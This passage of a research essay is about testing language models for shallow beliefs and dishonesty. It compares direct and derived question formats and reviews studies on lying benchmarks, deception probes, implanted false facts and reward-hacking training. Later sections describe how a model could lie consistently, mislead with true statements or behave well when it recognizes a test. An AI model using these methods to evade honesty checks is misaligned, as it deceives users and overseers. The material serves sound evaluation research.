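| "Much worse" to "much better" | 4.27 | 3.96 |
| "3 points worse" to "3 points better" | 4.03 | 3.97 |

With verbal labels, students tended to rate each of the two people who took the easy quiz as better than the other. Numerical labels almost removed this error. The students could see both scores, so poor memory doesn't explain the error.

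In another of Moore's experiments, 139 students took an easy or a hard quiz and compared themselves with others. The quiz's difficulty explained 29 percent of the variation in their answers on a verbal scale, 14 percent in their estimates of the percentage of people they had beaten, and 17 percent in derived answers. So the direct format did worse than the derived one only when its scale was vague. But precise wording did not remove the error, since students thought on average that they had beaten 59 percent of the group after the easy quiz and 40 percent after the hard one.

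Comerford and Soll's surveys about the economy are open to this objection because "better" and "worse" have no units. The objection applies much less to their surveys about Trump's and Biden's approval ratings. Respondents first learned how Gallup measures the ratings and then gave the change in points, yet the level still influenced their answers. The question "Which river is longer?" is even harder to misread.

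A tester can check whether a model has misread a question by putting both levels in the prompt and asking the same direct question. If the prompt gives ratings of 20 for last year and 30 for today, and the model still answers that the economy got worse, it probably interprets "worse" as "bad". If it answers "better", it interprets the word correctly, and the gap arises when it has to find the levels itself. Changing only the labels on the answer scale, as Moore did, is a less decisive test, because asking for a number of points might also prompt respondents to make a comparison they would otherwise have skipped. The change could therefore reduce substitution as well as misreading.

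### Knowing one item better than the other

In *The rational side of egocentrism in social comparisons*, Kruger, Windschitl and colleagues (2008) had 150 students play generals about to fight a war. Each student saw strength ratings for ten features of their own army and for either one or ten features of the enemy's. The ratings they saw were equally good on average for both armies.

| Enemy features shown | Chance of winning, both armies strong | Chance of winning, both armies weak |
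|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | 54% |
| Ten | 52% | 57% |

Students who knew little about the enemy were more confident when both armies were strong, as if they had judged only their own. Equal information removed this bias, and the remaining difference in the second row could be due to chance. Kruger and colleagues conclude that relying on the item one knows better can be sensible.

Moore and Small, in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* (2007), point out that someone who gets every question right on a test can't be sure that others did too. Since no one can have scored higher, the best guess is that others scored lower. If someone gets every question wrong, the best guess is that others did better.

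The same reasoning applies to a model that has read a lot about one river and little about another. Suppose the rivers in a region have an average length of $m = 500$ km, with a standard deviation of $s = 200$ km. The model recalls a length $x$ for each river, with a typical error of $e$. If the lengths and errors are normally distributed, the best estimate lies between the recalled figure and the regional average:

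$$\text{best estimate} = m + k\,(x - m), \qquad k = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}.$$

$k$ is 0.94 for a famous river with an error of 50 km and 0.50 for an obscure one with an error of 200 km. The table shows what happens when the model recalls the same figure for both.

| Recalled length of both rivers | Best estimate, famous river | Best estimate, obscure river | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 km | 876 km | 700 km | +176 km |
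| 500 km | 500 km | 500 km | 0 km |
| 100 km | 124 km | 300 km | −176 km |

The model should guess that the famous river is longer when both figures are high, and that the obscure one is longer when both are low. This creates a gap if the model states the recalled figures as the lengths but allows for their unreliability when it compares the rivers. For two recalled figures of 900 km, the derived answer is then 0 and the direct answer is +176 km. There is no gap if the model gives its best estimates when asked for the lengths, because the derived answer then includes the same adjustment.

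In a regression, the famous river's stated length would have a weight of +0.94 and the obscure river's −0.50, which gives a level effect of 0.44. That is about as large as the 0.40 in the invented approval ratings, but here the model has compared the rivers properly.

Kruger and colleagues think people do something similar. Someone who knows little about ancient Mesopotamia may guess that a rival knows equally little, and still expect to lose a quiz on the subject. The researchers consider both answers defensible, although the two are inconsistent. In two of their three studies, the bias appeared in direct answers but not in derived ones. In the war game, it appeared in both, as Moore and Small's account predicts.

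This defense works less well for changes over time. If someone barely remembers last year's approval rating, their best guess is usually close to this year's, because such ratings tend to move slowly. Someone who half trusts a memory that the rating rose from 38 to 42 should report a rise of about 2 points, and so should someone who half trusts a memory that it rose from 58 to 62. Poor memory makes the reported change smaller, but the past and present ratings should still have equal and opposite weights. In Comerford and Soll's regression, the predicted answers for two such people differed by about 12 points. Ratings that tend to return to a normal value would justify some difference, but hardly one that large.

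Moore and Small also warn against reading too much into a low weight on a comparison group. If everyone in a class knows their own height and the class average, their own heights will explain all the differences in how they compare themselves with the average, because the average is the same for everyone. This weakens the evidence from Klar and Giladi's students, whose views of other people's contentment had almost no weight. The problem matters less for pairs of rivers, since both lengths vary from one pair to the next.

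A tester can check for unequal information by choosing pairs of items that the model knows about equally well, judged by how much its stated levels vary between wordings. Unequal information is probably the cause if the level effect disappears for these pairs, and unlikely to be the cause if the effect remains.

Another check is to reverse the comparison, which doesn't change what the respondent knows. Kruger and colleagues asked some students how likely a former schoolmate was to beat a stranger at trivia, and others how likely the stranger was to beat the schoolmate. The students relied less on what they knew about the schoolmate when the question was about the stranger. Unequal information can't explain that difference, so some of the bias came from focusing on whichever person the question named first.

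### When the direct answer is the better one

A model's training data may include reports that unemployment fell in some country between two years but not the rate for either year, since news reports often give only the change. If a tester asks for the two rates and subtracts them, the derived answer is the difference between two guesses. The gap between it and the model's direct answer about the change then comes from shallow beliefs about the rates, so the direct answer is more reliable.

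Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2026), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, found a case where the direct format did better. They matched 203 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with news articles to make 1,613 pairs. Small open models gave a probability with and without the article, and the researchers took the difference. Separately, they asked the models directly whether the article should move the forecast up, down or not at all. They then compared both kinds of answer with how human forecasters on the site had moved. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the direct answers matched the human direction about 49 percent of the time and the derived ones 34 percent, close to the one-third expected from random guessing among three options.

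Yuan and colleagues' explanation is that a model can recognize that news makes an event more likely without being able to give two reliable probabilities. The scales may also contribute to the difference. The models gave probabilities on a ten-point scale, which can hide or exaggerate a small change. When asked directly, the larger models often answered that the forecast should not change, which counts as correct whenever the human forecasters had barely changed theirs.

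In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) asked two OLMo models about the popularity of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. The models either scored each one from 0 to 1,000 or said which of two was more popular. The researchers turned the pairwise choices into a ranking and compared both sets of answers with how often each name appeared in the models' training data.

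| Model | Correlation with training data, scores | Correlation with training data, pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The pairwise choices matched the training data better, but the test favored them. Each name received only three scores, whereas its place in the pairwise ranking depended on comparisons with 399 others, which averaged out much more noise. The models also had to justify their choices briefly but could not explain their scores. Popularity is also an unusual subject, because picking the more famous option isn't a shortcut, as it would be if the question were which of two rivers is longer.

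Developers face the same choice of format when they use language models to judge the work of other AI systems, because a judge can score each piece separately or choose the better of two. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that judge recorded speech, five of which could compare two clips. When the researchers made a clip 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five tended to choose the louder version, on average 58 percent of the time (counting ties as half). Yet one of them, SQ-LLM, gave both versions identical scores. Another, UniSRM, barely changed its scores when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, but in direct comparisons it chose the version with added silence only 7 percent of the time.

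Direct comparison made the judges more sensitive to small differences, including ones unrelated to quality. Human listeners also preferred the louder clips, 61 percent of the time, so the judges may have learned this preference from people. But in another test, the judges preferred the wordier of two sentences with the same meaning 71 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the listeners.

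Direct answers are therefore more trustworthy when the model's sources usually report the change or comparison itself, or when the difference is too small to show up on the scale used for levels. When the levels are well-documented figures in fixed units, derived answers are more trustworthy, especially if the items differ in some noticeable but irrelevant way, such as fame or loudness.

When the facts are available, the tester can check which format is more accurate. Otherwise, the tester can ask other questions that depend only on the direction of change. A model that has really learned that unemployment fell should also tend to answer that employers found it harder to hire. If the direct answer agrees with answers like this and stays the same across wordings, while the stated rates vary widely, the direct answer is probably better grounded than the rates.

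### When there is no settled view

When two question formats give different answers about which of two conversations a model prefers, the model may have no stable preference for them to measure. This differs from a factual question, such as the length of a river, which has a correct answer whether or not the model knows it.

In a small 2026 experiment, Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, answered two kinds of question about the same conversations. In each conversation, a user asked for a summary and then scolded the model for several turns. In some versions, the user apologized and praised the model over the last four turns, and in others the scolding continued. After every turn, the model rated how it was doing from 1 to 7. It also read pairs of complete conversations and said which had been better to go through.

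The model consistently preferred conversations that ended with an apology and praise. But neither its total rating nor its final rating reliably predicted its choices. In one case, the experimenter moved the apology and praise earlier so that the conversation ended with scolding. The total rating rose from 48.4 to 52.8, yet the model still chose the version that ended with the apology. In another case, the model chose a conversation with a final rating of 1.29 over one with a final rating of 1.85.

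A judgment of a whole conversation need not equal the sum of the judgments made along the way, so these conflicts are not gaps in the same sense as those for rivers. The two kinds of question may have measured different things, and the model may have had a stable way of answering each.

Repeating each question can help separate that possibility from having no settled view. In 29 of 84 comparisons, the model changed its choice when the experimenter swapped the labels on the two conversations, so it had no clear preference in those pairs. Its other choices were more stable. The experimenter reworded the question three times for 45 of the pairs, and in the 31 that gave a clear choice under every wording, the choice was always the same. The tester may be measuring two different things if answers are stable within each format but conflict between formats, while the model may have no settled view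 if its answers within a format keep changing.

### Signs of a shallow belief besides a gap

To find out which answer is shallow, testers need evidence besides the gap. For example, they can argue against each answer and see whether the model keeps it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a new session, they asked a model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it one of the arguments and asked again. They tested seven models this way, with reasoning turned off.

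| Model | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% |

Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the average rate by 7 percentage points. The argument's length made little consistent difference.

A model that abandons 97 percent of its correct answers is probably giving up many that it knows well, so this test partly measures how readily the model gives in overall. To avoid that problem, the tester can compare answers within one model, arguing against the direct answer in one session and against each level in others. If the model abandons the direct answer but keeps the levels, the direct answer is more likely to be the shallow one. The tester should also try good arguments against wrong answers,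 because a model that never changes its mind is also poorly grounded.

Another option is to give the model new evidence and check whether the answers that should change do so by the right amount. Suppose a model says that an approval rating rose from 38 to 42. The tester tells it that the pollster has corrected last year's figure to 45, and asks again about the change. The answer should go from a rise of 4 points to a fall of 3. If the model is instead reporting whether 42 is a good rating, its answer should stay the same. This test measures by experiment how much weight the model gives the earlier figure, whereas the regression infers it from differences between items.

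The tester should also correct the later figure in separate sessions, since a model may underreact to any new information. Yuan and colleagues found that their models usually changed their forecasts too little after reading the news, compared with human forecasters. If a model responds properly to a corrected figure for this year but ignores one for last year, it is neglecting the past. If it ignores both, it is underreacting to new information in general.

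Experiments with implanted facts show why one kind of check is not enough. Slocum and colleagues tried three ways to make a model believe 24 false facts, which ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods. The first was a persuasive prompt. The second, mechanistic editing, changes the parts of the model that seem to store a fact. The third trains the model on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true.

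| Method | Does the fact shape answers to related questions? | Does it survive challenge? |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | usually | often not |
| Mechanistic editing | rarely | no |
| Synthetic documents | usually | usually, except for obvious falsehoods |

A model can use a fact from its prompt when it writes code and makes rough estimates, yet abandon that fact when someone disputes it. A tester who asked only related questions would mistake the fact for a deep belief.

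Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model believe prompted facts more deeply. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the prompt each time, and then tested it with new false facts in the prompt. On simple questions, it acted on a new fact without mentioning the prompt 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent before training. When challenged repeatedly, it still gave up these facts more readily than models trained on documents about those specific facts. Further training to stop the model from citing the prompt raised its scores on several tests. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this also makes the scores harder to trust, because the training rewarded the behavior that the tests measure.

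An implanted belief can pass all of these tests and still not influence what a model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view when asked, applied it to related tasks and defended it in debate. They then trained the model to exploit flaws in coding tasks. Such training can make a model misbehave in other ways, but telling it in the training prompt that the exploits are acceptable largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny hoped the implanted belief would have the same effect.

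It did the opposite. The models trained on the documents misbehaved more, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehavior, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen them. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between reward hacking and bad behavior. They were trying to implant a view about what is acceptable, and a factual belief, such as the length of a river, may be easier to implant.

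### Validating the test with known beliefs

A tester who knew which of a model's beliefs were shallow could check whether gaps identify them. One way to do this is to implant facts. A researcher could invent pairs of lakes and train a model on documents that give different information about different pairs.

| What the documents say about a pair of lakes | Expected result if the two-format test works |
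|---|---|
| The area of each lake, in many contexts | Direct and derived answers agree |
| The same, with far more mentions of the smaller lake | A gap in favor of the smaller lake if the model relies on fame |
| Only which lake is larger | Correct direct answers, but unstable areas |

The second row tests for a shortcut, and the third tests whether a tester can recognize a sound direct answer when the levels are guesses. The researcher would also challenge each answer and ask related questions, to see whether the gaps match these other signs of depth.

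Slocum and colleagues, Sutradhar and Roger, and Jose and Stastny all worked with roughly the kind of model this would need. Some of their questions also call for something like derived answers, because they ask for estimates that depend on an implanted fact. But they studied how to implant beliefs and what effects those beliefs have, not whether a gap between two formats reveals a shallow belief.

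Such a validation could easily become circular. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, researchers use essentially the same methods to check whether they have implanted a belief as they would to find out whether any model has one. If those methods are unreliable, the "known" depth is unreliable too. The lake experiment partly avoids this because the researcher controls what the documents say. Even without knowing what the model believes, the researcher knows whether the documents gave the lakes' areas and which lake they mentioned more often.

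Implanted facts may also differ from facts that a model learns in the ordinary way. Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers on a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, and the classifiers still labeled most implanted facts as false. The exceptions were the most plausible facts, including all events from after the model's original training data ended. Invented lakes should be similarly plausible, since nothing the model has already learned contradicts them.

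## What the test can say about honesty

The two-format test could not show whether a model is lying, even if experiments with invented lakes showed that gaps reliably reveal shallow beliefs. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, and a gap shows only that the model's answers disagree with each other.

### A slip and a lie can look the same

Suppose an airline uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The share of the airline's flights that arrived on time fell from 82 percent last year to 76 percent this year. The model believes this, in the sense that it answers according to these figures whenever it isn't speaking for the airline. In separate chats, customers ask for last year's figure, for this year's figure, and whether punctuality has improved.

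| | Last year | This year | Has it improved? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and coherent | 82% | 76% | no | no |
| Honest and incoherent | 82% | 76% | yes | yes |
| Dishonest and coherent | 76% | 82% | yes | no |
| Dishonest and incoherent | 82% | 76% | yes | yes |

The honest but incoherent model reports an improvement because it rates 76 percent as a good figure, which is attribute substitution. The dishonest and incoherent model says "yes" because the airline wants customers to hear good news, but it gives the same three answers, so nobody could tell the two models apart from those answers.

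The dishonest but coherent model consistently swaps the two figures. A model that had learned them the wrong way round and answered honestly would give the same answers, so answers without a gap don't show honesty either. To tell honest models from dishonest ones, a tester needs to know something else, such as what the model believes or what it might gain by lying.

### Why the derived format is harder to slant

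The best argument for using the test to look for dishonesty is that lying about a change takes one false answer in the direct format but coordination between two answers in the derived one. If a model makes the airline look 5 points better in every answer, subtraction removes that bias from the derived change. The model must add 12 points more to this year's figure than to last year's to turn the fall of 6 points into a rise of 6. It could do this by taking 6 points off last year's figure and adding 6 to this year's, but making last year look worse is not an obvious way to make an airline look good.

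Separate sessions make false answers harder to keep consistent, because a question about one year doesn't reveal which other year the tester will ask about. If the tester asks about three years in a row, the false figure for the middle year has to be higher than the first year's and lower than the third's.

A model that slants its answers crudely should therefore slant the direct answer more than the derived one. The direct answer should differ from the derived one in the direction of the view the model promotes.

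### Democrats under a Democratic president

Comerford and Soll used this reasoning to check whether their respondents had been sincere. They cite studies in which Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about political and economic facts when researchers paid them for correct answers. Some people may therefore support their party by giving answers they don't believe, which researchers call partisan cheerleading.

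The president was a Democrat during the 2012 surveys. In the direct format, a Democrat who wanted to make him look good could simply answer that the economy had improved. In the indirect format, the same person would have to rate the current economy highly and remember to rate the previous year's economy lower. Cheerleading should therefore have made Democrats more optimistic in the direct format than in the indirect one.

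In the April survey they were less optimistic, by 0.24 for the coming year and 0.36 for the past year on the scale from −1 (worse) to 1 (better). Attribute substitution explains this easily, since many Democrats also felt bad about the economy after the 2008 financial crisis.

The argument shows that cheerleading was not the main cause of the gap, but it doesn't rule out some cheerleading. Republicans' forecasts were 0.93 lower in the direct format, compared with 0.24 for Democrats. We would see these figures if the direct format lowered everyone's forecasts by about 0.59, and party loyalty then raised Democrats' forecasts by about 0.35 and lowered Republicans' by the same amount. The loyalty effect could be cheerleading, or it could be sincere if Republicans felt worse about the economy and mistook that feeling for a trend. Comerford and Soll reject cheerleading only as the "primary mechanism"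 in their discussion of the April survey, though they put the point more strongly for the June one.

The argument depends on two features of the surveys. The recruiting company had recorded each respondent's party, so the researchers knew which way each respondent might want to slant an answer. The economy was also weak, so substitution and cheerleading pushed Democrats toward opposite answers. In a strong economy that was slipping, both would have led Democrats to answer "better", and the direction of the gap would not have distinguished one from the other.

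### Giving a model a motive

A language model has no recorded party affiliation that would suggest its motives. A tester can guess at them, such as pleasing the user or favoring the company that built the model, but may be wrong. Supplying a motive in the prompt and then reversing it is safer. In this invented example, a model answers the questions about punctuality once with no role, once as a writer for the airline, and once as a writer for a rival airline.

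| Role in the prompt | Direct answer | Derived answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −6 | +8 |
| Writer for the airline | +7 | −6 | +13 |
| Writer for a rival | −3 | −6 | +3 |

The motives in the prompts can't explain the 8-point gap that appears without any role, so substitution or another innocent cause is more likely. The roles widen or narrow that gap by 5 points. If the model also slanted the levels to suit its role, the derived answer would change from row to row. The surveys could not separate these effects as clearly, because the researchers could not assign people to parties at random.

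So the cheerleading argument applies to models, but only for motives the tester thinks of. The prompt must also supply a motive without supplying evidence. If the prompt mentions that the airline has just won a punctuality award, the model may sincerely change its estimate.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used pressure of this kind to measure lying in 30 models. Their benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. One prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply. The researchers count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives without pressure.

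Ten leading models, all now out of date, lied in between 26.6 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0 percent (Grok 2) of examples. No model was clearly honest in more than 46 percent of examples, because models also often evaded the question. The researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdict 86.4 percent of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 percent of the cases where it had either lied or been honest.

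MASK supplies a motive to lie and a separate measure of belief, which a bare comparison of formats lacks. If a model's neutral answers disagree with each other, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief about the fact and do not count a lie. The main result of a two-format test, a gap between neutral answers, would therefore be a reason to set the item aside in MASK.

A tester could combine the two methods by first asking the direct and level questions neutrally, keeping only the items without a gap, and then repeating the questions for those items under pressure. A gap that appears only under pressure is much better evidence of slanting than one that was there from the start.

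MASK also gives some evidence that a model can be consistent without being honest. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60), and larger models' neutral answers passed the consistency checks more often. But part of the fall in honesty may arise because models with more consistent beliefs have more facts they can be counted as lying about. Suppose two models each lie about half of the facts on which they have a consistent belief. If one has consistent beliefs about 50 percent of the facts and the other about 90 percent, they will lie about 25 and 45 percent of all the facts, respectively.

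Any such method assumes that neutral questions reveal what a model believes. Smolin and Wilder tested this assumption in 2026 while studying how to predict models' decisions. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted other answers over 90 percent as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining replies did. It worked much less well for weak models.

They also found that a model's belief can change from one session to the next. They asked two models, neither among the strongest, to reason about each case several times and to state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model that reasons before answering can thus sincerely reach different conclusions in two sessions, and a tester who asks only once in each session could mistake the difference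 for a lie.

### Contradictions as a measure of deception

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for deception in models that had been given no motive to deceive. They gave 16 models lists of facts about who can contact whom, using invented names, and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. In one example, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Lucy can't reach Alice, because no fact connects Brandon to Anna. After the model answered, the researchers asked in the same conversation about a shorter part of the chain with the same missing link, such as whether Brenda can reach Anna.

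Wu and colleagues count it as deceptive behavior when the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. They reason that an easy question is more likely to reveal what the model believes, so the wrong answer to the harder question contradicts that belief. They also ask each question in reverse ("Is it true that Lucy cannot contact Alice?") to cancel out any preference for "yes" or "no". The table shows the resulting score, which runs from 0 to 1, for six OpenAI models on chains of ten people.

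| Model | Deceptive behavior score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.27 |
| o3-mini | 0.00 |
| o4-mini | 0.00 |

Long questions are harder, and Wu and colleagues accept that this score alone can't distinguish deceit from guessing. They add a second score, for what they call deceptive intention, which compares accuracy on complete chains, where the right answer is that contact is possible, with accuracy on broken chains of the same length. A model that guesses evenly should do equally well on both, while one that tends to invent links will do better on the complete chains. Across the 16 models, the two scores rose together, with a rank correlation above 0.69, and Wu and colleagues take high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

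But a model can score high on both without deceiving anyone. Suppose it always answers short questions correctly but loses track in long ones, and then answers that contact is possible with probability $q$. It will be wrong about a share $q$ of the broken chains, so its behavior score is $q$. It will be right about a share $q$ of the complete chains and $1-q$ of the broken ones, so its intention score is

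$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0.5$, the scores are 0.5 and 0. With $q = 0.9$, they are 0.9 and about 2.2. The second score separates an even guess from a lopsided one, but a lopsided guess is not a lie. For example, someone who sees a long list of connected people and answers "probably, yes" has made a substitution rather than lied.

Two of the study's results favor this innocent reading. The contradictions appeared when the task became hard for the model, at about 5 people for the weaker models and 20 for the stronger ones. The researchers also added a motive to deceive by having the user express a strong intuition that a path existed. In the two models for which they report results, this pushed the intention score towards inventing links but barely changed the behavior score. If the contradictions had measured deceit, the motive should have produced more of them.

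The design is still useful for a two-format test. All the facts are in the prompt, so ignorance can't explain a wrong answer, and the tester can make the task harder by adding one person at a time. If the gap between formats grows with difficulty but doesn't vary with motive, the model probably failed to work out the answer. A gap is more suspicious if it varies with motive and appears even on easy items.

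### How a dishonest model could pass

Slanting a derived answer takes coordination, which is hard for a model unless someone has done it in advance. The airline could put the false figures, 76 and then 82 percent, in the hidden instructions that precede every chat. Each session would then start from the same figures, and the levels and the direct answer would agree. Training could have the same effect without any instructions.

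A capable model might also keep its false answers consistent without help. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure in MASK, one of which tests whether a model that has stated a falsehood will stand by it when asked again. Consistency is even easier when a model sees several questions together. GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent on stock returns this way. It had no reason to lie, but a lying model could use the same ability to keep its answers consistent.

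Models may also recognize a test and behave well during it. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts with placeholder names such as "ABC Company" or "John Doe", because a model could infer that its answer would not deceive anyone. A plain question about a river or an approval rating is less likely to look like a test of honesty, but it also gives the model no reason to lie. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would answer if it had a reason to lie.

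A model can also give consistent answers from a point of view that isn't its usual one. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther and an astronomer who believes that the Sun goes round the Earth. A model that plays the astronomer well will give coherent answers about the planets. Whether it is lying depends on whether we judge it by the character's beliefs or by those of the ordinary assistant. The researchers use the assistant's beliefs, which they define as what the model consistently answers when it has no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a falsehood can harm a user whether or not the model was in character.

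Comparing formats would miss deception that involves no false statements, because true statements can't contradict each other. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. The airline's model, for example, could answer every question about punctuality by truthfully saying that most flights arrive on time. MASK also leaves out deception by omission.

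The most basic objection is that a model's answers may not express beliefs at all. Andrews and Sarkar warn that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which "may or may not correspond" to its true beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, add that a model can base its reply on everything the prompt includes or leaves out, so clever prompting alone can't reveal what it "really thinks". They note that economists have raised the same problem about people. Respondents may take the way a researcher asks a question as a hint about the answer, and responding to that hint is neither careless nor dishonest.

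### Looking for truth inside the model

If a model can stage its answers, a tester might do better to examine its internal activity. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do this using consistency alone. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the model's internal activity both times and trained a probe, a small classifier that turns this activity into a probability that the answer is true.

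They did not tell the probe which answers were correct. With $p^+$ for the probability it gives to "Yes" and $p^-$ for the probability it gives to "No", training made the following penalty as small as possible:

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is the negation check used on forecasters. A probe could pass it by always outputting 50 percent, but the other term would then be 0.25. The total is close to zero only when one probability is near 1 and the other near 0. The hope was that truth would be one of the few features inside a model that behave this way.

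The probes averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, excluding a model that had already trained on most of the test material. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after a correction for favoring one option. Probes trained with the correct answers reached 83.7 percent, so the information was present in the models.

The more interesting result for honesty came from misleading prompts. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to lead the models to answer it wrongly too. This worked on UnifiedQA but not on most of the other models.

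| UnifiedQA | Ordinary prompts | Misleading prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| Consistency probe | 82.1% | 83.8% |

The model's answers got worse while the probe's did not, so the probe had detected something that the false examples left intact. A comparison of formats can't detect it, because it uses only the model's answers, which the prompt has already influenced.

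Levinstein and Herrmann could not reproduce the success on another model, LLaMA 30B, using simple statements and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Their probes had a very low penalty but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate, where 50 is the lowest possible score. In the model's last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and statements with one 0.04. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the consistency requirement perfectly.

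A better method might hide the grammar from the probe, but their deeper objection would remain. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that the statement might have,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{ or not } P) = 1.$$

A probe that detects statements that are both true and widely believed will be just as consistent as one that detects truth. Checking more laws of probability would rule out some alternatives, but far from all of them. Comparing the two question formats has the same limitation. A model that always reports what most people think about rivers, both for the lengths and for the comparison, could show no gap between the formats and still not be reporting its own best estimate.

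Training a probe on labeled statements doesn't solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on true and false statements about other subjects, then tested them on scientific facts, where they were 81 to 83 percent accurate. On negated versions of such facts, they were right only 37 to 41 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that even an accurate probe might not show the model's beliefs, because the model may not use the information the probe extracts. They later built on these objections when they proposed conditions for belief-like states.

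Von Klinski and colleagues confirmed in 2026 that such confusions are common. They tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from models that answered either as an ordinary assistant or as one of the 15 characters. Many probes failed, especially when the researchers placed the true and false answers after the same character's instructions, so that the probes could not use the instructions to distinguish them.

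The researchers then tested whether probes could distinguish truth from three things that usually accompany it: likelihood, the speaker's belief, and compliance with instructions. In the first test, the prompt made a false answer more likely than the true one. In the second, the model played someone who privately believed that 7 × 6 = 13. In the third, the prompt asked for an answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three, but its training data included answers that conflicted with instructions, so its training covered one of these distinctions.

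The lies in such tests mostly come from prompts. *Did you lie?* examines 13 models that developers trained to lie, and whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of what they say. Detectors that use a model's internal activity or the probabilities it gives to words did better on more capable models when a prompt had asked for the lie. All of them did much worse when the lie came from training. These 13 models would also suit a trial of the two-format test, because the tester would know which answers were lies and could check whether the gaps pointed towards the falsehood or whether training had made the levels false as well.
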